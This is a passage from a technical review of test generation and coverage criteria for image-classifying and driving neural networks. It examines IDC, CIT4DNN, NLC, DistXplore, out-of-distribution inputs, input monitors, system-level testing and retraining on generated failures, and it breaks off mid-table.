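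Error rates on synthetic and real pictures can match even if different animals and poses cause the errors. Suppose a network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 synthetic pictures and 100 of their 1,000 real counterparts. If the errors are unrelated, only about ten pairs will fail in both versions, so knowing that a synthetic picture fails doesn't help predict whether its real counterpart will. If the same animals and poses cause both sets of errors, nearly all 100 synthetic failures could recur in the real pictures. The networks in this experiment had also never learned from real pictures, whereas a tester's network usually has, and nobody had searched for synthetic pictures that would make them fail. Such a search favours whatever fools the network, including artefacts.

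Passing synthetic tests is no guarantee either. Odunlami and colleagues prove that if real and synthetic pictures don't overlap at all, a sufficiently flexible type of network can come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible error on synthetic pictures while its error on real ones satisfies

$$\text{err}_{\text{real}} \ge 1 - \text{err}^*_{\text{real}} - \varepsilon,$$

where $\text{err}^*_{\text{real}}$ is the lowest possible error on real pictures. They built such a network by training it on correctly labelled synthetic pictures and wrongly labelled real ones. It was wrong on 0.5% of the synthetic pictures and 99.25% of the real ones. Ordinary training would almost never produce this network, as they say themselves, but no test made only of synthetic pictures could expose it.

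Researchers could test directly whether synthetic failures recur on real images by collecting synthetic images that a network gets wrong and a similar set that it gets right, then finding or photographing a real counterpart for each. If the network fails more often on the real counterparts of the first set, the synthetic failures are due at least partly to the scenes themselves. The size of the difference would show how many synthetic failures a developer has to examine to find one that matters on the road.

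## Can coverage be measured over valid inputs only?

Neuron coverage rises with invalid inputs as well as valid ones, so a higher score need not mean a better test suite. Hand-built feature maps measure the variety of the inputs instead, but someone has to choose the features. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) uses a VAE to learn them from the training images. Its measure, IDC, does not use the neurons of the network under test, so a test suite gets the same score whichever network it is for.

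### Counting combinations in latent space

IDC scores a test suite as follows:

1. A validity checker rejects pictures that are unlike the training data.
2. The VAE's encoder turns each remaining picture into latent coordinates.
3. The program ignores coordinates that hardly vary from picture to picture, because they carry no information.
4. It discards pictures that lie unusually near to or far from the centre of the latent space. The tester chooses what share of the distribution to keep, such as 99.99%.
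5. It divides each coordinate into intervals that are equally probable under a standard normal distribution.
6. It counts the combinations of $t$ intervals, each from a different coordinate, that occur in at least one picture. The score is this count divided by the number of possible combinations.

The validity checker has to run first because an encoder returns coordinates for any image, including an invalid one. *TEASMA* (2023) points out that these coordinates are usable only for inputs that follow the distribution of the VAE's training set.

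With $k$ coordinates and $p$ intervals in each, the number of combinations is

$$\binom{k}{t}\,p^{\,t},$$

minus any that can't occur in the part of the latent space that the tester chose to keep. Suppose a VAE for digits has three coordinates, which happen to control slant, thickness and width. Four equally probable intervals have their boundaries at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. For pairwise coverage, $t = 2$. There are three pairs of coordinates (slant with thickness, slant with width, thickness with width), and each has $4 \times 4 = 16$ pairs of intervals, which makes 48. All 48 can occur, since the third coordinate is free to take whatever value keeps the picture within the permitted distance from the centre.

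A digit at (0.9, −0.3, 0.2) falls into intervals 4, 2 and 3, so it covers three of the 48 pairs. A digit at (1.1, −0.5, −1.2) falls into intervals 4, 2 and 1. It repeats the pair for slant and thickness and adds two new ones, which brings the score to 5/48, or 10.4%. A third digit at (2.8, −0.3, 0.2) slants far more than the other two but adds no new pairs, because interval 4 includes everything above 0.67. The smallest suite that covers all 48 pairs has 16 digits.

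In most of their experiments, Dola and colleagues used 20 intervals per coordinate and combinations of three coordinates. One of their MNIST VAEs has nine informative coordinates, which gives 672,000 combinations. A single image covers 84 of them. Counting combinations of all the coordinates, as *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* had proposed, would be infeasible because a CIFAR-10 VAE with 63 informative coordinates has $20^{63}$ of them, or about $10^{82}$.

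### Does a higher IDC score mean better tests?

Dola and colleagues first checked whether IDC responds to the variety of tests rather than their number. They used dSprites, an artificial collection of images of white squares, ellipses and hearts whose size, rotation and position are known. A suite with shapes of two sizes covered 60.64% of the combinations. Adding about 12,000 images of a third size raised this to 70.93%, while adding about 221,000 more images of the first two sizes raised it only to 63.16%. Adding a new feature value increased coverage more in 585 of 750 such comparisons. Rotation was the exception, probably because a square turned by 90 degrees looks the same.

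The evidence that IDC scores track failures is much weaker. Dola and colleagues built sequences of 20 suites from real test images and found rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between a suite's IDC score and the number of its images that a network misclassified. But each suite contained the previous one plus new images, so neither number could fall. The number of images in a suite would have had practically the same correlation with misclassifications. A useful test would compare suites of equal size.

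Another of their experiments compares suites that aren't nested. It uses mutation testing, in which a program introduces faults into a network's training and the tester counts how many of the faulty networks a suite can tell apart from the original. On FashionMNIST, images of footwear and bags covered 25.17% of the combinations and exposed 91.93% of the faults. Images of clothing covered more combinations (36.67%) but exposed fewer faults (80.64%). On MNIST, digits that lean left covered only 36.34% of the combinations but exposed every fault. Dola and colleagues fairly conclude that mutation testing is insensitive to the variety of features, but the same figures are also evidence against using IDC to predict which suite will expose more faults, at least faults of these kinds.

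They also added generated tests, 1,000 at a time, to the original test images. The tests came from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and the seven simple changes in DeepTest. The IDC score rose by at least 1% in 20 of 25 cases, compared with six for strong neuron activation coverage. Distance-based surprise coverage, which counts how many different levels of surprise the tests reach, rose that much in 17 cases, and its overall difference from IDC was not statistically significant. A measure that rises with every new kind of test is useful for noticing novelty, but it may rise just as easily for tests that reveal nothing.

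This comparison can't measure how much IDC gains by excluding invalid inputs, because the checker had already removed the out-of-distribution tests. By construction, IDC is insensitive to whatever its checker rejects, so it matters most whether the checker rejects the right pictures. Dola and colleagues used likelihood regret, which is the improvement in how well a VAE explains a picture after its encoder is trained further on that picture alone. A familiar picture leaves little room for improvement.

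IDC's threshold for digits was set using clothes, photographs, random noise and plain colours as the invalid examples. Telling digits apart from these is the same easy task that made DAIV's error rates look low. Nobody asked people to judge the pictures that passed. On 2,000 generated CIFAR-10 tests, three checkers accepted between 1,628 and 1,845, so whether some tests count depends only on the choice of checker. Checking 10,000 digits with likelihood regret took more than two hours, over 99% of IDC's running time. A faster checker reduced the total for CIFAR-10 from about three hours to 15 minutes.

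### Generating the combinations that are missing

A program that can list the combinations that no test covers can also generate pictures for them. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) does this for the whole latent space at once. It builds a covering array, a table in which each row contains one interval for every coordinate, and every possible combination of $t$ intervals appears in at least one row. For each row, it picks a random point within the intervals, and the VAE's decoder turns the point into a picture.

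The tester can restrict the points to a region that has a chosen probability. Rare inputs lie mostly beyond the shell that contains nearly all samples, though the rare region also includes points very close to the centre. Suppose the points have two coordinates and the rare region lies between 2.90 and 3.26 from the centre. A row requires the first coordinate to be between −0.67 and 0 and the second to be above 0.67. If the random point is (−0.3, 2.5), its distance from the centre is 2.52, which is too small, so a constraint solver replaces it with a point such as (−0.2, 3.0) that satisfies both the row and the distance requirement.

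CIT4DNN covers rare inputs far more efficiently than random sampling. For a region that contains about one MNIST sample in 10,000, it covered every combination of three intervals with 16,100 images in 74 seconds. Random sampling drew 1.5 billion points in an hour and covered 88% of the combinations.

To find failures, Dola and colleagues ran two networks on each picture and counted disagreements. For TaxiNet (runway pictures for steering an aircraft) and Udacity (simulated driving), two outputs counted as a disagreement if they had opposite signs and differed by more than 5% of the output range. The table gives disagreements as a percentage of the tests. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the sum of the two networks' error rates on real test images. Two classifiers can't disagree on those images more often than this, because at least one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree.

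| Dataset | Central 99% of the distribution | Next 0.99% | Next 0.0099% | Most that is possible on real test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.2 | 11.3 | 19.6 | 2.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 24.4 | 25.6 | 27.0 | 14.2 |
| SVHN | 18.6 | 21.9 | 24.6 | 8.3 |
| TaxiNet | 12.9 | 16.3 | 17.0 | Not applicable |
| Udacity | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 | Not applicable |

For MNIST, there were 768 disagreements among the ordinary inputs and 3,145 among the rarest. Dola and colleagues infer that failures become denser as inputs become rarer. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that CIT4DNN doesn't target a network's weaknesses and that rare inputs may not expose them. The Udacity row fits this objection, unlike the MNIST row. However, the Udacity VAE was poor. Only 27% of the real test images had a generated image close to them, so its "rare"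 images may not correspond to rare driving scenes.

The more serious problem is that nobody labelled the pictures, so some of the disagreements may concern ambiguous or unreadable ones, which probably become more common towards the edge of the latent space. Even in the central region, the classifiers disagreed about twice as often as the highest rate possible on real test images. This may be partly because a covering array, by design, gives unusual combinations as much weight as common ones, and partly because some pictures were blurred or ambiguous.

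Dola and colleagues measured realism only for the central region. They expect pictures too far from it to stop resembling the training data, and they plan to look for the point where this happens. Asking people to label 200 pictures from each region would be an easy way to start, and would also show how much of the fourfold rise on MNIST consists of true failures.

CIT4DNN's tests were varied. Dola and colleagues compared the tool with an improved version of DeepHyperion by counting the cells each one filled in DeepHyperion's maps of digit features. CIT4DNN's ordinary and rare tests together filled more cells in under two minutes than the other tool did in an hour. But unreadable digits can also fill cells, so the count doesn't show how many of the tests were valid.

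In another comparison, Sinvad found 842 disagreements among ordinary MNIST inputs in five hours, more than CIT4DNN's 671. CIT4DNN then reordered the columns of its covering array to get a second batch of new tests, which brought its total to 1,339 in 50 seconds. In the rare region, CIT4DNN found more than 50 times as many disagreements as Sinvad, but Sinvad does not target that region.

CIT4DNN calculates its 100% coverage score from the points it chose in latent space, so the score would be the same even if the decoder turned some of those points into unrecognizable images. A stricter version would run the decoded images through IDC's checker and encoder and then recount the combinations.

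### When "distribution" means the distribution of activations

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, also call their criterion distribution-aware, but they mean the distribution of neuron outputs inside the network under test. Their criterion, neural coverage or NLC, measures how widely the outputs of each layer spread and how strongly they vary together:

$$\text{NLC} = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} \left|\operatorname{cov}(o_i, o_j)\right|,$$

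where $m_l$ is the number of neurons in layer $l$ and $o_i$ is the output of neuron $i$. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. If a layer has two neurons with variances 4 and 9 and a covariance of −3, it contributes $(4 + 9 + 3 + 3)/4 = 4.75$.

NLC is designed to address two weaknesses of neuron coverage, which treats neurons as independent and reduces each continuous output to "activated" or "not activated". But its formula does not depend on whether a picture is valid, so an unreadable picture that produces unusual activations raises NLC, just as it can raise neuron coverage.

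Yuan and colleagues tested whether NLC distinguishes variety from quantity. They compared the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with suites made by copying 100 of them many times and adding faint noise to each copy. The figures show how much each suite adds to the coverage that the training data had already reached in the ResNet50 network.

| Suite | k-multisection coverage | NLC |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real test images | 8.52% | 1.03 |
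| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 26.96% | 0.05 |
| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 28.37% | 0.47 |

They also tested adversarial examples, which are images with small changes calculated to make the network fail. NLC was 1.0 for the ordinary test images and 2.4 and 22.9 for examples from two different attacks. When they altered 1,000 test images in the same way but kept only changes that did not affect whether the network's answer was correct, NLC stayed at 0.20 or below. Neuron boundary coverage rose from 0 for the ordinary images to 3.33% for one set of these altered images, so it was responding to unfamiliar noise rather than to failures.

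Guiding a test generator with NLC led to a higher failure rate than making random changes or using any of the other criteria. However, the generator's crude validity check accepted a picture if fewer than 20% of the pixels had changed, or if no pixel had changed by as much as 40% of the brightness range. The first condition alone would allow a black patch over nearly a fifth of the picture, which could hide the object.

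A tester can reject invalid pictures first and calculate NLC on the rest, much as Berend did with neuron coverage, so IDC isn't the only way to restrict coverage to valid inputs. Its more distinctive advantage is that it counts combinations out of a known total, so a tester can see which ones are missing.

### What a second team found about NLC

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) re-ran part of the NLC study with the same networks. Their main objection is that the score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger suite still contains the first two.

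Yuan and colleagues anticipated this and update the score only when it rises, so the result depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, the program keeps all four tests and ends at 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, it ignores the other two and stays at 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found that the lowest score was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.42% below on ImageNet. These differences are small compared with the gaps in the table of noisy copies, but they could reverse a close comparison between two suites.

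NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. It adds up scores from all the layers, but the last layer supplied over 89% of the total in every case, so in practice NLC mostly measures that layer.

Kim and colleagues also question an assumption behind Yuan and colleagues' original tests, that harmlessly altered images make a weaker suite than ordinary ones. In a mutation test with 101 faulty networks, the altered images exposed 46 and the ordinary ones 44. That difference is very small, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the altered suite was ten times smaller, as it was in the original comparison. The result shows that altered images have some use, but not that they are better than ordinary ones. Kim and colleagues mention IDC's strong correlation with fault detection in their overview but didn't re-run that test, so the evidence for the correlation still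 comes from the nested suites.

### What a latent space leaves out

Dola and colleagues acknowledge that latent coordinates may not match features that people would recognise. One coordinate can mix slant with thickness, or several can share one feature. They argue that this doesn't matter for the score, since any difference between pictures must appear somewhere in the coordinates. But a developer who learns that interval 17 of coordinate 6 never occurs together with interval 2 of coordinate 9 won't know what to photograph. Decoding a point from the missing combination into a picture would help, if the picture is clear.

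The argument also assumes that the VAE encodes every difference that matters. A VAE learns to reconstruct images without information about the task, so a detail that covers few pixels contributes little to its training, even if it is a distant pedestrian. For ImageNet, Dola and colleagues shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels to save training time, while the networks under test used 224 by 224. Features lost in the smaller images can't affect the score.

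The number of features found in the same data also depends on the VAE. For FashionMNIST, the number of informative coordinates ranged from 4 to 15 across four VAEs, and for CIFAR-10 from 11 to 63, so the same test images received clearly different scores. Dola and colleagues recommend the VAE whose latent coordinates come closest to a standard normal distribution, which is sensible because the intervals are based on that distribution. If a coordinate's values cluster near zero, its outer intervals stay empty and no realistic suite can reach 100%. A score such as 60% therefore means little unless the reader knows which VAE produced it, and two teams can compare scores only if they use the same one.

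No choice of VAE can add features that the training data lack. If a driving dataset contains only summer scenes, the VAE has no examples from which to learn a coordinate for snow, and a test suite could reach 100% coverage without including a snowy road. The checker would probably reject any snowy images the tester added later. A written design domain that includes snow would reveal the gap, but IDC doesn't use one.

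## Do failures on out-of-distribution inputs matter for safety?

Suppose a driving network trained only on summer recordings steers wrongly on a snowy road. A tester who filters inputs by likelihood would probably discard this failure, although the car may well meet snow. Whether it is sensible to discard it depends on how often the car will meet such roads and what happens when the network steers wrongly on them.

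### The case for setting them aside

Training makes a network accurate on inputs like its training examples, but Dola and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees its accuracy on other inputs. A failure on a very different input is therefore weak evidence that the training didn't work.

Someone also has to look at each failed test and decide what caused it. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 failures take 83 hours. Dola and colleagues' checker rejected 42% of tests on average. If the same share of these failures is invalid, 35 of those hours would be spent on inputs the network was never meant to handle. Dola and colleagues warn that developers may respond by giving up on test generators.

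Out-of-distribution (OOD) tests can also distort estimates of reliability. Suppose a network gets 1% of 10,000 ordinary test pictures wrong. A tester then adds 2,000 OOD pictures, and the network gets 60% of them wrong. The error rate for the combined set is 10.8%. If only one input in 10,000 is OOD in actual use, the error rate in use is 1.006%.

### The case for keeping them

All of this assumes that the network will rarely receive such inputs, or that nobody expects it to handle them. Ahmed and Courville give examples where neither assumption holds. A naturalist may photograph a species that no classifier has been trained on, and a patient may have a condition that was absent from the training data. A self-driving car may encounter a new type of vehicle that moves differently from those in its training data. In each case the system should detect that the input is unfamiliar, and the naturalist's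 program should request expert help.

A network with no error output can't do this by itself, and its confidence may stay high on out-of-distribution inputs. Ahmed and Courville suggest that shared texture is one reason. If the only furry animal in the training data is a cat, a classifier can do well by learning to recognise fur, and it may then confidently label a different furry animal a cat. An attacker can search for such inputs, so their rarity in ordinary use offers no protection.

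The training data are also an unreliable guide to what a system must handle. A rare traffic sign can be within a car's design domain but almost absent from its training pictures. The automotive standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any component breaking, for example when a perception system misinterprets a scene. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them, and it aims to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. A search confined to inputs similar to the training data is poorly suited to finding the unknown ones, but a failure on an OOD picture can reveal one if the scene could really occur.

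Ahmed and Courville's distinction between semantic and other changes resolves part of the disagreement. A picture of a dog made unusual by a camera artefact or an odd background should still be labelled "dog". If the picture shows an animal that isn't on the list of labels, the system should report the animal as unfamiliar. Both tests have a correct outcome, so the system can fail them. It is much harder to say what a developer should learn from a wrong label on random static, unless the camera can produce static when it breaks.

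### Searching for valid OOD failures

In *DistXplore*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) object to treating out-of-distribution inputs as invalid. They show digits and house numbers that Dola and colleagues' VAE rejects but people can still read, and argue that a deployed system should handle such images. Riccio and Tonella similarly found that a checker of the same design rejected 30% of the digits people considered valid.

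Their tool, DistXplore, changes whole sets of pictures instead of one picture at a time. To test whether a network confuses 5s with 6s, it starts with 100 training pictures of 5s and makes many altered copies of the set by shifting, rotating, brightening or otherwise changing the pictures. It limits how many pixels may change and by how much. It then compares the network's raw scores for each altered set with its scores for real 6s, using the maximum mean discrepancy:

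$$\text{MMD}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j).$$

Here $X$ holds the scores for the $m$ altered 5s, $Y$ holds the scores for the $n$ real 6s, and $k$ is a similarity that equals 1 for identical scores and approaches 0 for very different ones. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each group and 0.1 between them, the discrepancy is $0.8 - 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.4$. If the similarity between groups rises to 0.7, the discrepancy falls to 0.2. A genetic search keeps the sets with the lowest discrepancy, swaps pictures between them and alters some pictures again, for up to 30 rounds.

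DistXplore aims to find failures that a defence would miss. Wang and colleagues tested its failures on two programs that detect adversarial examples. One of them, Attack as Defense, measures how easily a further attack changes the network's answer, since adversarial examples tend to be fragile. Across ten networks, it detected 24% to 68% of DistXplore's failures, with an average of 43%, compared with an average of 94% for PGD, a standard attack that follows the network's gradient. The other detector separated DistXplore's failures from ordinary inputs better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.97, though it separated most of the other tools' failures better still. Neither detector is a density checker, so these results don't show how many of DistXplore's failures would get past a VAE.

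Wang and colleagues also inspected 10,000 failures for each network and report that at least 95% were valid on every dataset. This strongly supports the claim that a generator can find many readable failures without staying close to the training distribution. It is weaker evidence that these are true failures, because their definition of validity requires only that a picture be relevant to the task. If a set of 5s gets scores like those of 6s, the pictures may have misled the network, or some of them may have started to look like 6s. The limits on pixel changes make the second explanation less likely, but we can't tell from the discrepancy alone which happened.

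### Weighing failures by how often they occur

Both sides are partly arguing about probabilities, which an operational profile makes explicit. The profile states how likely each input is in actual use. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the next input is $x$, and $f(x)$ is 1 when the network gets $x$ wrong and 0 otherwise, then

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x p(x)\, f(x).$$

A camera is unlikely to record the same pixels twice, so any practical calculation has to group inputs. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide the input space into small cells. They estimate how likely an input is to fall in each cell during use and how robust the network is within that cell, then combine these estimates into a probability of misclassification per input, with a confidence level.

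Suppose a network detects obstacles for a fleet of cars and processes 10 million scenes a day. A test generator finds 1,000 strange kinds of scene on which the network always fails. Each occurs once in a billion scenes, so together they contribute $1{,}000 \times 10^{-9} = 10^{-6}$ to the probability of failure, or ten failures a day. The generator also finds failures in scenes with low sun on a wet road. These make up one in 1,000 scenes, and the network gets a tenth of them wrong, which contributes $10^{-3} \times 0.1 = 10^{-4}$, or 1,000 failures a day. Counting kinds of failure gives 1,000 strange ones and one common one, but in use the common one causes 100 times as many errors as all the strange ones combined.

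Errors also differ in what they cost. If $p_i$ is the probability of scene type $i$, $f_i$ is the share of such scenes that the network gets wrong and $s_i$ is the harm from each error, then

$$\text{expected harm per scene} = \sum_i p_i\, f_i\, s_i.$$

Suppose that low sun makes the network detect an obstacle that isn't there and the car brakes briefly, a harm of 1. In the strange scenes, the network misses something like an overturned lorry and the car hits it, a harm of 10,000. The strange scenes then contribute $10^{-6} \times 10^4 = 10^{-2}$ and low sun only $10^{-4}$, which reverses the ranking. The two contributions would be equal if a collision were 100 times as harmful as needless braking.

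Despite the reversal, low sun is still the best single problem to fix, unless one repair would handle more than ten of the strange kinds of scene at once. Each strange kind contributes only $10^{-5}$, a tenth of what low sun does. The choice of what to repair first therefore depends heavily on whether 1,000 reported failures have separate causes or a single one.

The hardest part is estimating the probabilities. If a kind of scene never occurs in a million independent recordings, its true frequency could still be as high as about three in a million (at 95% confidence). That is 3,000 times the one-in-a-billion figure in the example, and would mean up to 30 such scenes a day for this fleet. A density model trained on those recordings can't do much better, because it has no other evidence about scenes that are missing from them. The weighting is therefore more reliable for choosing between fairly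 common failures than for deciding that a severe failure is rare enough to ignore.

### Choosing tests by probability and weakness

Huang and colleagues built their hierarchical testing method around this kind of weighting. They want to spend the testing budget where inputs are common and the network is weak:

1. A VAE's encoder turns each training picture into a small Gaussian distribution in latent space. The average of these distributions serves as an estimate of how common any combination of features is.
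2. For each picture in the test set, the program takes this density and multiplies it by an indicator of weakness. One indicator is how steeply the network's error rises when the pixels change. Another is based on how close the network's output is to its output for a picture of another class.
3. The pictures with the highest products become the seeds.
4. A genetic search looks for failures close to each seed. It first looks for any misclassification, and once most of its candidates are misclassified, it also favours those that look most like the seed.

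The search can't change any pixel by more than a limit $r$, chosen because real pictures with different labels are at least $2r$ apart. On MNIST, $r$ is a tenth of the brightness range. This limit is much stricter than those of most generators, and it should nearly always preserve the label. It also rules out fog, rotation and most other changes that a user would notice.

The selected seeds had between 3.5 and 12 times the density of randomly chosen ones, depending on the dataset, largely because density was one of the selection criteria. The failure rates are a better sign that the selection works. PGD found failures near 79% of the selected MNIST seeds, compared with 42% of random ones. Huang and colleagues' own search found them near 68% of selected seeds, compared with 21% of random ones.

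They also estimated the proportion of possible pictures around a seed that the network gets wrong. Assuming their logarithms are natural, the proportion around a typical CIFAR-10 seed was about one in a million for random seeds and one in 12 for selected ones. On MNIST, it was only about one in four billion even for selected seeds. A deliberate search can still find those failures, but random camera noise almost never would. So a failure near a common picture can still be rare, and for MNIST the method seems more useful for resisting attackers than for predicting errors in ordinary use.

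The ranking also leaves out severity. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes future inputs will follow the training distribution. For the car trained on summer recordings, it would give almost no weight to a snowy road, even if it snows often where the car is sold. Huang and colleagues plan to allow for such shifts in later versions. A developer could already replace the training density with frequencies from another source, such as weather records.

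### A monitor in front of the network

Dola and colleagues suggest that deployed systems use a validity checker as a monitor, which returns an error for any input it rejects. Testers would run the network only on inputs that the monitor accepts, and test the monitor separately on a much wider range, including OOD inputs. Dola and colleagues expect this to make coverage meaningful again, because tests with invalid inputs would count towards the monitor's coverage instead of inflating the network's. A wrong label on an OOD picture would also be easier to interpret. The system has worked as designed if the monitor rejects the picture, but if the monitor accepts it, the error reaches the user and counts against the whole system.

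With $a(x) = 1$ when the monitor accepts an input and 0 when it rejects it, the probability of an undetected failure is

$$\sum_x p(x)\, a(x)\, f(x).$$

Dola and colleagues' checker for house numbers wrongly rejected 2.4% of real house numbers and wrongly accepted 6.19% of photographs from another dataset. Suppose it monitors a deployed system that receives a million pictures, of which 1,000 are not house numbers. It would stop 938 of these and let 62 through, but it would also reject about 24,000 house numbers, so 96% of its alarms would be false. A network with 96% accuracy would get about 39,000 of the accepted house numbers wrong, if the monitor's rejections are unrelated to the network's errors. In this example, nearly all the undetected failures are on in-distribution inputs, which the monitor was never meant to stop.

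The 62 is probably too low for realistic conditions, because photographs of animals and vehicles are easy to distinguish from house numbers. As a harder test, Ahmed and Courville recommend training a classifier on all but one category of a dataset, checking whether the system flags the missing one, and repeating this for every category. They also propose narrower groups, such as six kinds of spider, where the missing category looks much like the others. Because real anomalies are rare, they want evaluations to include the share of alarms that are correct. The AUROC doesn't depend on this rarity, so a monitor can score well on it and still produce mostly false alarms.

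An attacker needs an input that passes the monitor and fools the network, and can search for both properties at once. DistXplore similarly searches for failures whose scores resemble those of ordinary inputs. Testers of the two-part design should therefore also search for inputs that defeat the monitor and the network together.

Rejecting an input has to be safe too. A website can ask for another photograph, but a car at motorway speed needs a fallback, such as slowing down or handing over to a driver who is ready, and testers have to check that fallback as well. If snow is within the car's design domain, a monitor that rejects every image of a snowy road prevents wrong answers but leaves the car unable to drive as intended.

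### From a wrong output to a crash

Even an undetected error may do no harm. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), a study of driving systems, distinguishes model-level testing, which checks a network's predictions on a fixed set of images, from system-level testing, which lets the network drive and checks for events such as leaving the road. Most of the failures that image-based test generators report are model-level.

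In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how often errors in one module of a driving system cause the whole system to fail. (The first author is a different Wang from *DistXplore*'s, but Xiaofei Xie worked on both papers.) The system has separate modules for perceiving objects, predicting their movements, planning a path and controlling the car. The researchers took 100 simulated drives that had gone normally, added random noise to the output of one module at a time, and repeated each experiment three times. The table shows the average share of drives that then failed.

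| Module and size of the noise | Small | Moderate | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: position or size of detected objects (10%, 20%, 50%) | 3% | 4% | 19% |
| Prediction: future positions of objects (0.1, 0.5, 1 metre) | 1% | 17% | 45% |
| Planning: points on the planned path (0.1, 0.2, 0.5 metres) | 3% | 15% | 31% |

The paper reports 6% for moderate perception noise, but its three runs average 4%. The other modules can often compensate for perception errors. If the system misjudges a distant vehicle that never comes near its path, the error has no effect.

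Two existing tools that search for dangerous traffic situations gave similar results. They produced 363 collisions in the same system, and Wang and colleagues could attribute only 15 (4%) to perception alone. In most of the others, several modules had made errors beforehand. Still, the noise experiment is only indirect evidence about generated tests. It moved and resized the boxes around detected objects but never removed one, and failing to detect an overturned lorry is a much worse error than misplacing it slightly.

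By contrast, networks that steer directly from camera pictures have no separate modules to correct their mistakes, and the evidence suggests that testing them on single pictures understates the danger. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared checking predictions on single pictures with letting the network drive in the same scenarios. Whenever the two methods disagreed, the check on single pictures was more optimistic, because the errors looked acceptably small there but accumulated during driving until the car left its lane. Its follow-up, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), also found that tests on fixed pictures missed many safety violations, and it identified no situations in which they would be as accurate as tests in which the network drives.

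The average error can even fail to distinguish a network that drives well from one that drives badly. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compares two networks with similar prediction errors on recorded data. One completed most of its trials, while the other crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

Much of the difference between these results may come from whether errors persist. At 20 metres per second, a car whose heading is off by half a degree drifts sideways about 17 centimetres every second. If the error changes direction at random from frame to frame, most of the drift cancels out. If the error always points the same way and nothing corrects it, a car 1.8 metres wide reaches the edge of a 3.5-metre lane in about five seconds.

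This affects which OOD failures deserve attention. A pixel-level change that fools a network on one frame may have no effect on the car, unless an attacker can repeat it. Snow or a dust storm changes every frame for minutes at a time, and could push the network's errors in the same direction throughout. The sum for expected harm therefore needs another factor, the probability $h_i$ that a wrong output in situation $i$ leads to a failure of the whole system:

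$$\text{expected harm per scene} = \sum_i p_i\, f_i\, h_i\, s_i.$$

Tests on single images can estimate only $f_i$. To estimate $h_i$, a tester has to let the system drive through the unusual conditions with the monitor and fallback switched on.

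## Does retraining on generated failures help, and what do invalid ones do?

A neural network has no faulty line of code to patch, so developers usually turn its failures into extra training examples. *RobOT* (2021) argues that a test for a network is useful only if retraining with it improves the network, and that researchers had largely overlooked this step. Pei and colleagues had tried retraining in 2017, and their tool's inputs gave up to 3% better accuracy than the same number of random or adversarial inputs.

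The usual procedure is:

1. Run a test generator and collect the reported failures.
2. Give each failure the label of its seed.
3. Add the failures to the training data.
4. Train the network again, or continue training it for a while.
5. Compare its accuracy before and after.

Nobody looks at the pictures at any point, so every failure that has lost its label enters the training data with a wrong one.

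### Accuracy on what?

A network can memorise the failures it trained on, so a good score on those same pictures means little. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) calls this kind of retest likely misleading. There are three better yardsticks:

- **The original test set** measures whether the network still handles ordinary inputs.
- **Held-out generated failures** measure whether it now handles more pictures of the kind the generator makes.
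- **Fresh real data**, collected separately and preferably under the conditions of use, measure whether users will see fewer errors.

Most researchers test retrained networks on held-out failures, which take no extra effort to collect. Vekariya and colleagues retrained each network on failures found with one coverage measure, then tested it on failures found with other measures and on the original test set.

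| Dataset | Accuracy on held-out failures, before | After | Change on the original test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.66% | 89.44% | Fell by less than 1 point |
| SVHN | 7.12% | 68.63% | Fell by less than 1 point |
| GTSRB | 1.13% | 77.94% | Fell by 2.0 to 3.1 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.39% | 85.44% | Rose by about 3.6 points |

The average gain of 77.5 points on held-out failures is large partly because the starting values are low by construction. The generator kept only pictures that the network got wrong, whereas random guessing among ten digits would score about 10%. The held-out failures also came from the same seeds as the training failures and were altered in similar ways. A network could therefore train on a foggy copy of a traffic sign and then be tested on a blurred copy of the same sign.

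The original test set wasn't independent either, because its correctly classified images were the seeds. On CIFAR-100, the gain must come from images that weren't seeds, since the network already classified every seed correctly. But retraining usually makes a network misclassify some images it used to classify correctly. Here the training data included altered copies of the seeds, which may have reduced such errors on the test set, so the net gain might well be smaller on new photographs.

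Vekariya and colleagues describe the changes on the original test sets as negligible. That is hard to accept for GTSRB, where the network started with an error rate of 0.31%. Losing 2.0 to 3.1 points of accuracy means it makes 7 to 11 times as many errors on ordinary traffic signs.

### Failures that teach a wrong answer

Riccio and Tonella's audit makes it possible to estimate how many wrong labels a generator would add. Suppose a developer adds 10,000 reported failures, each with its seed's label, and the audit's rates hold:

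| Generator and dataset | Readable, right label | Readable, wrong label | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz, MNIST | 9,900 | 100 | 0 |
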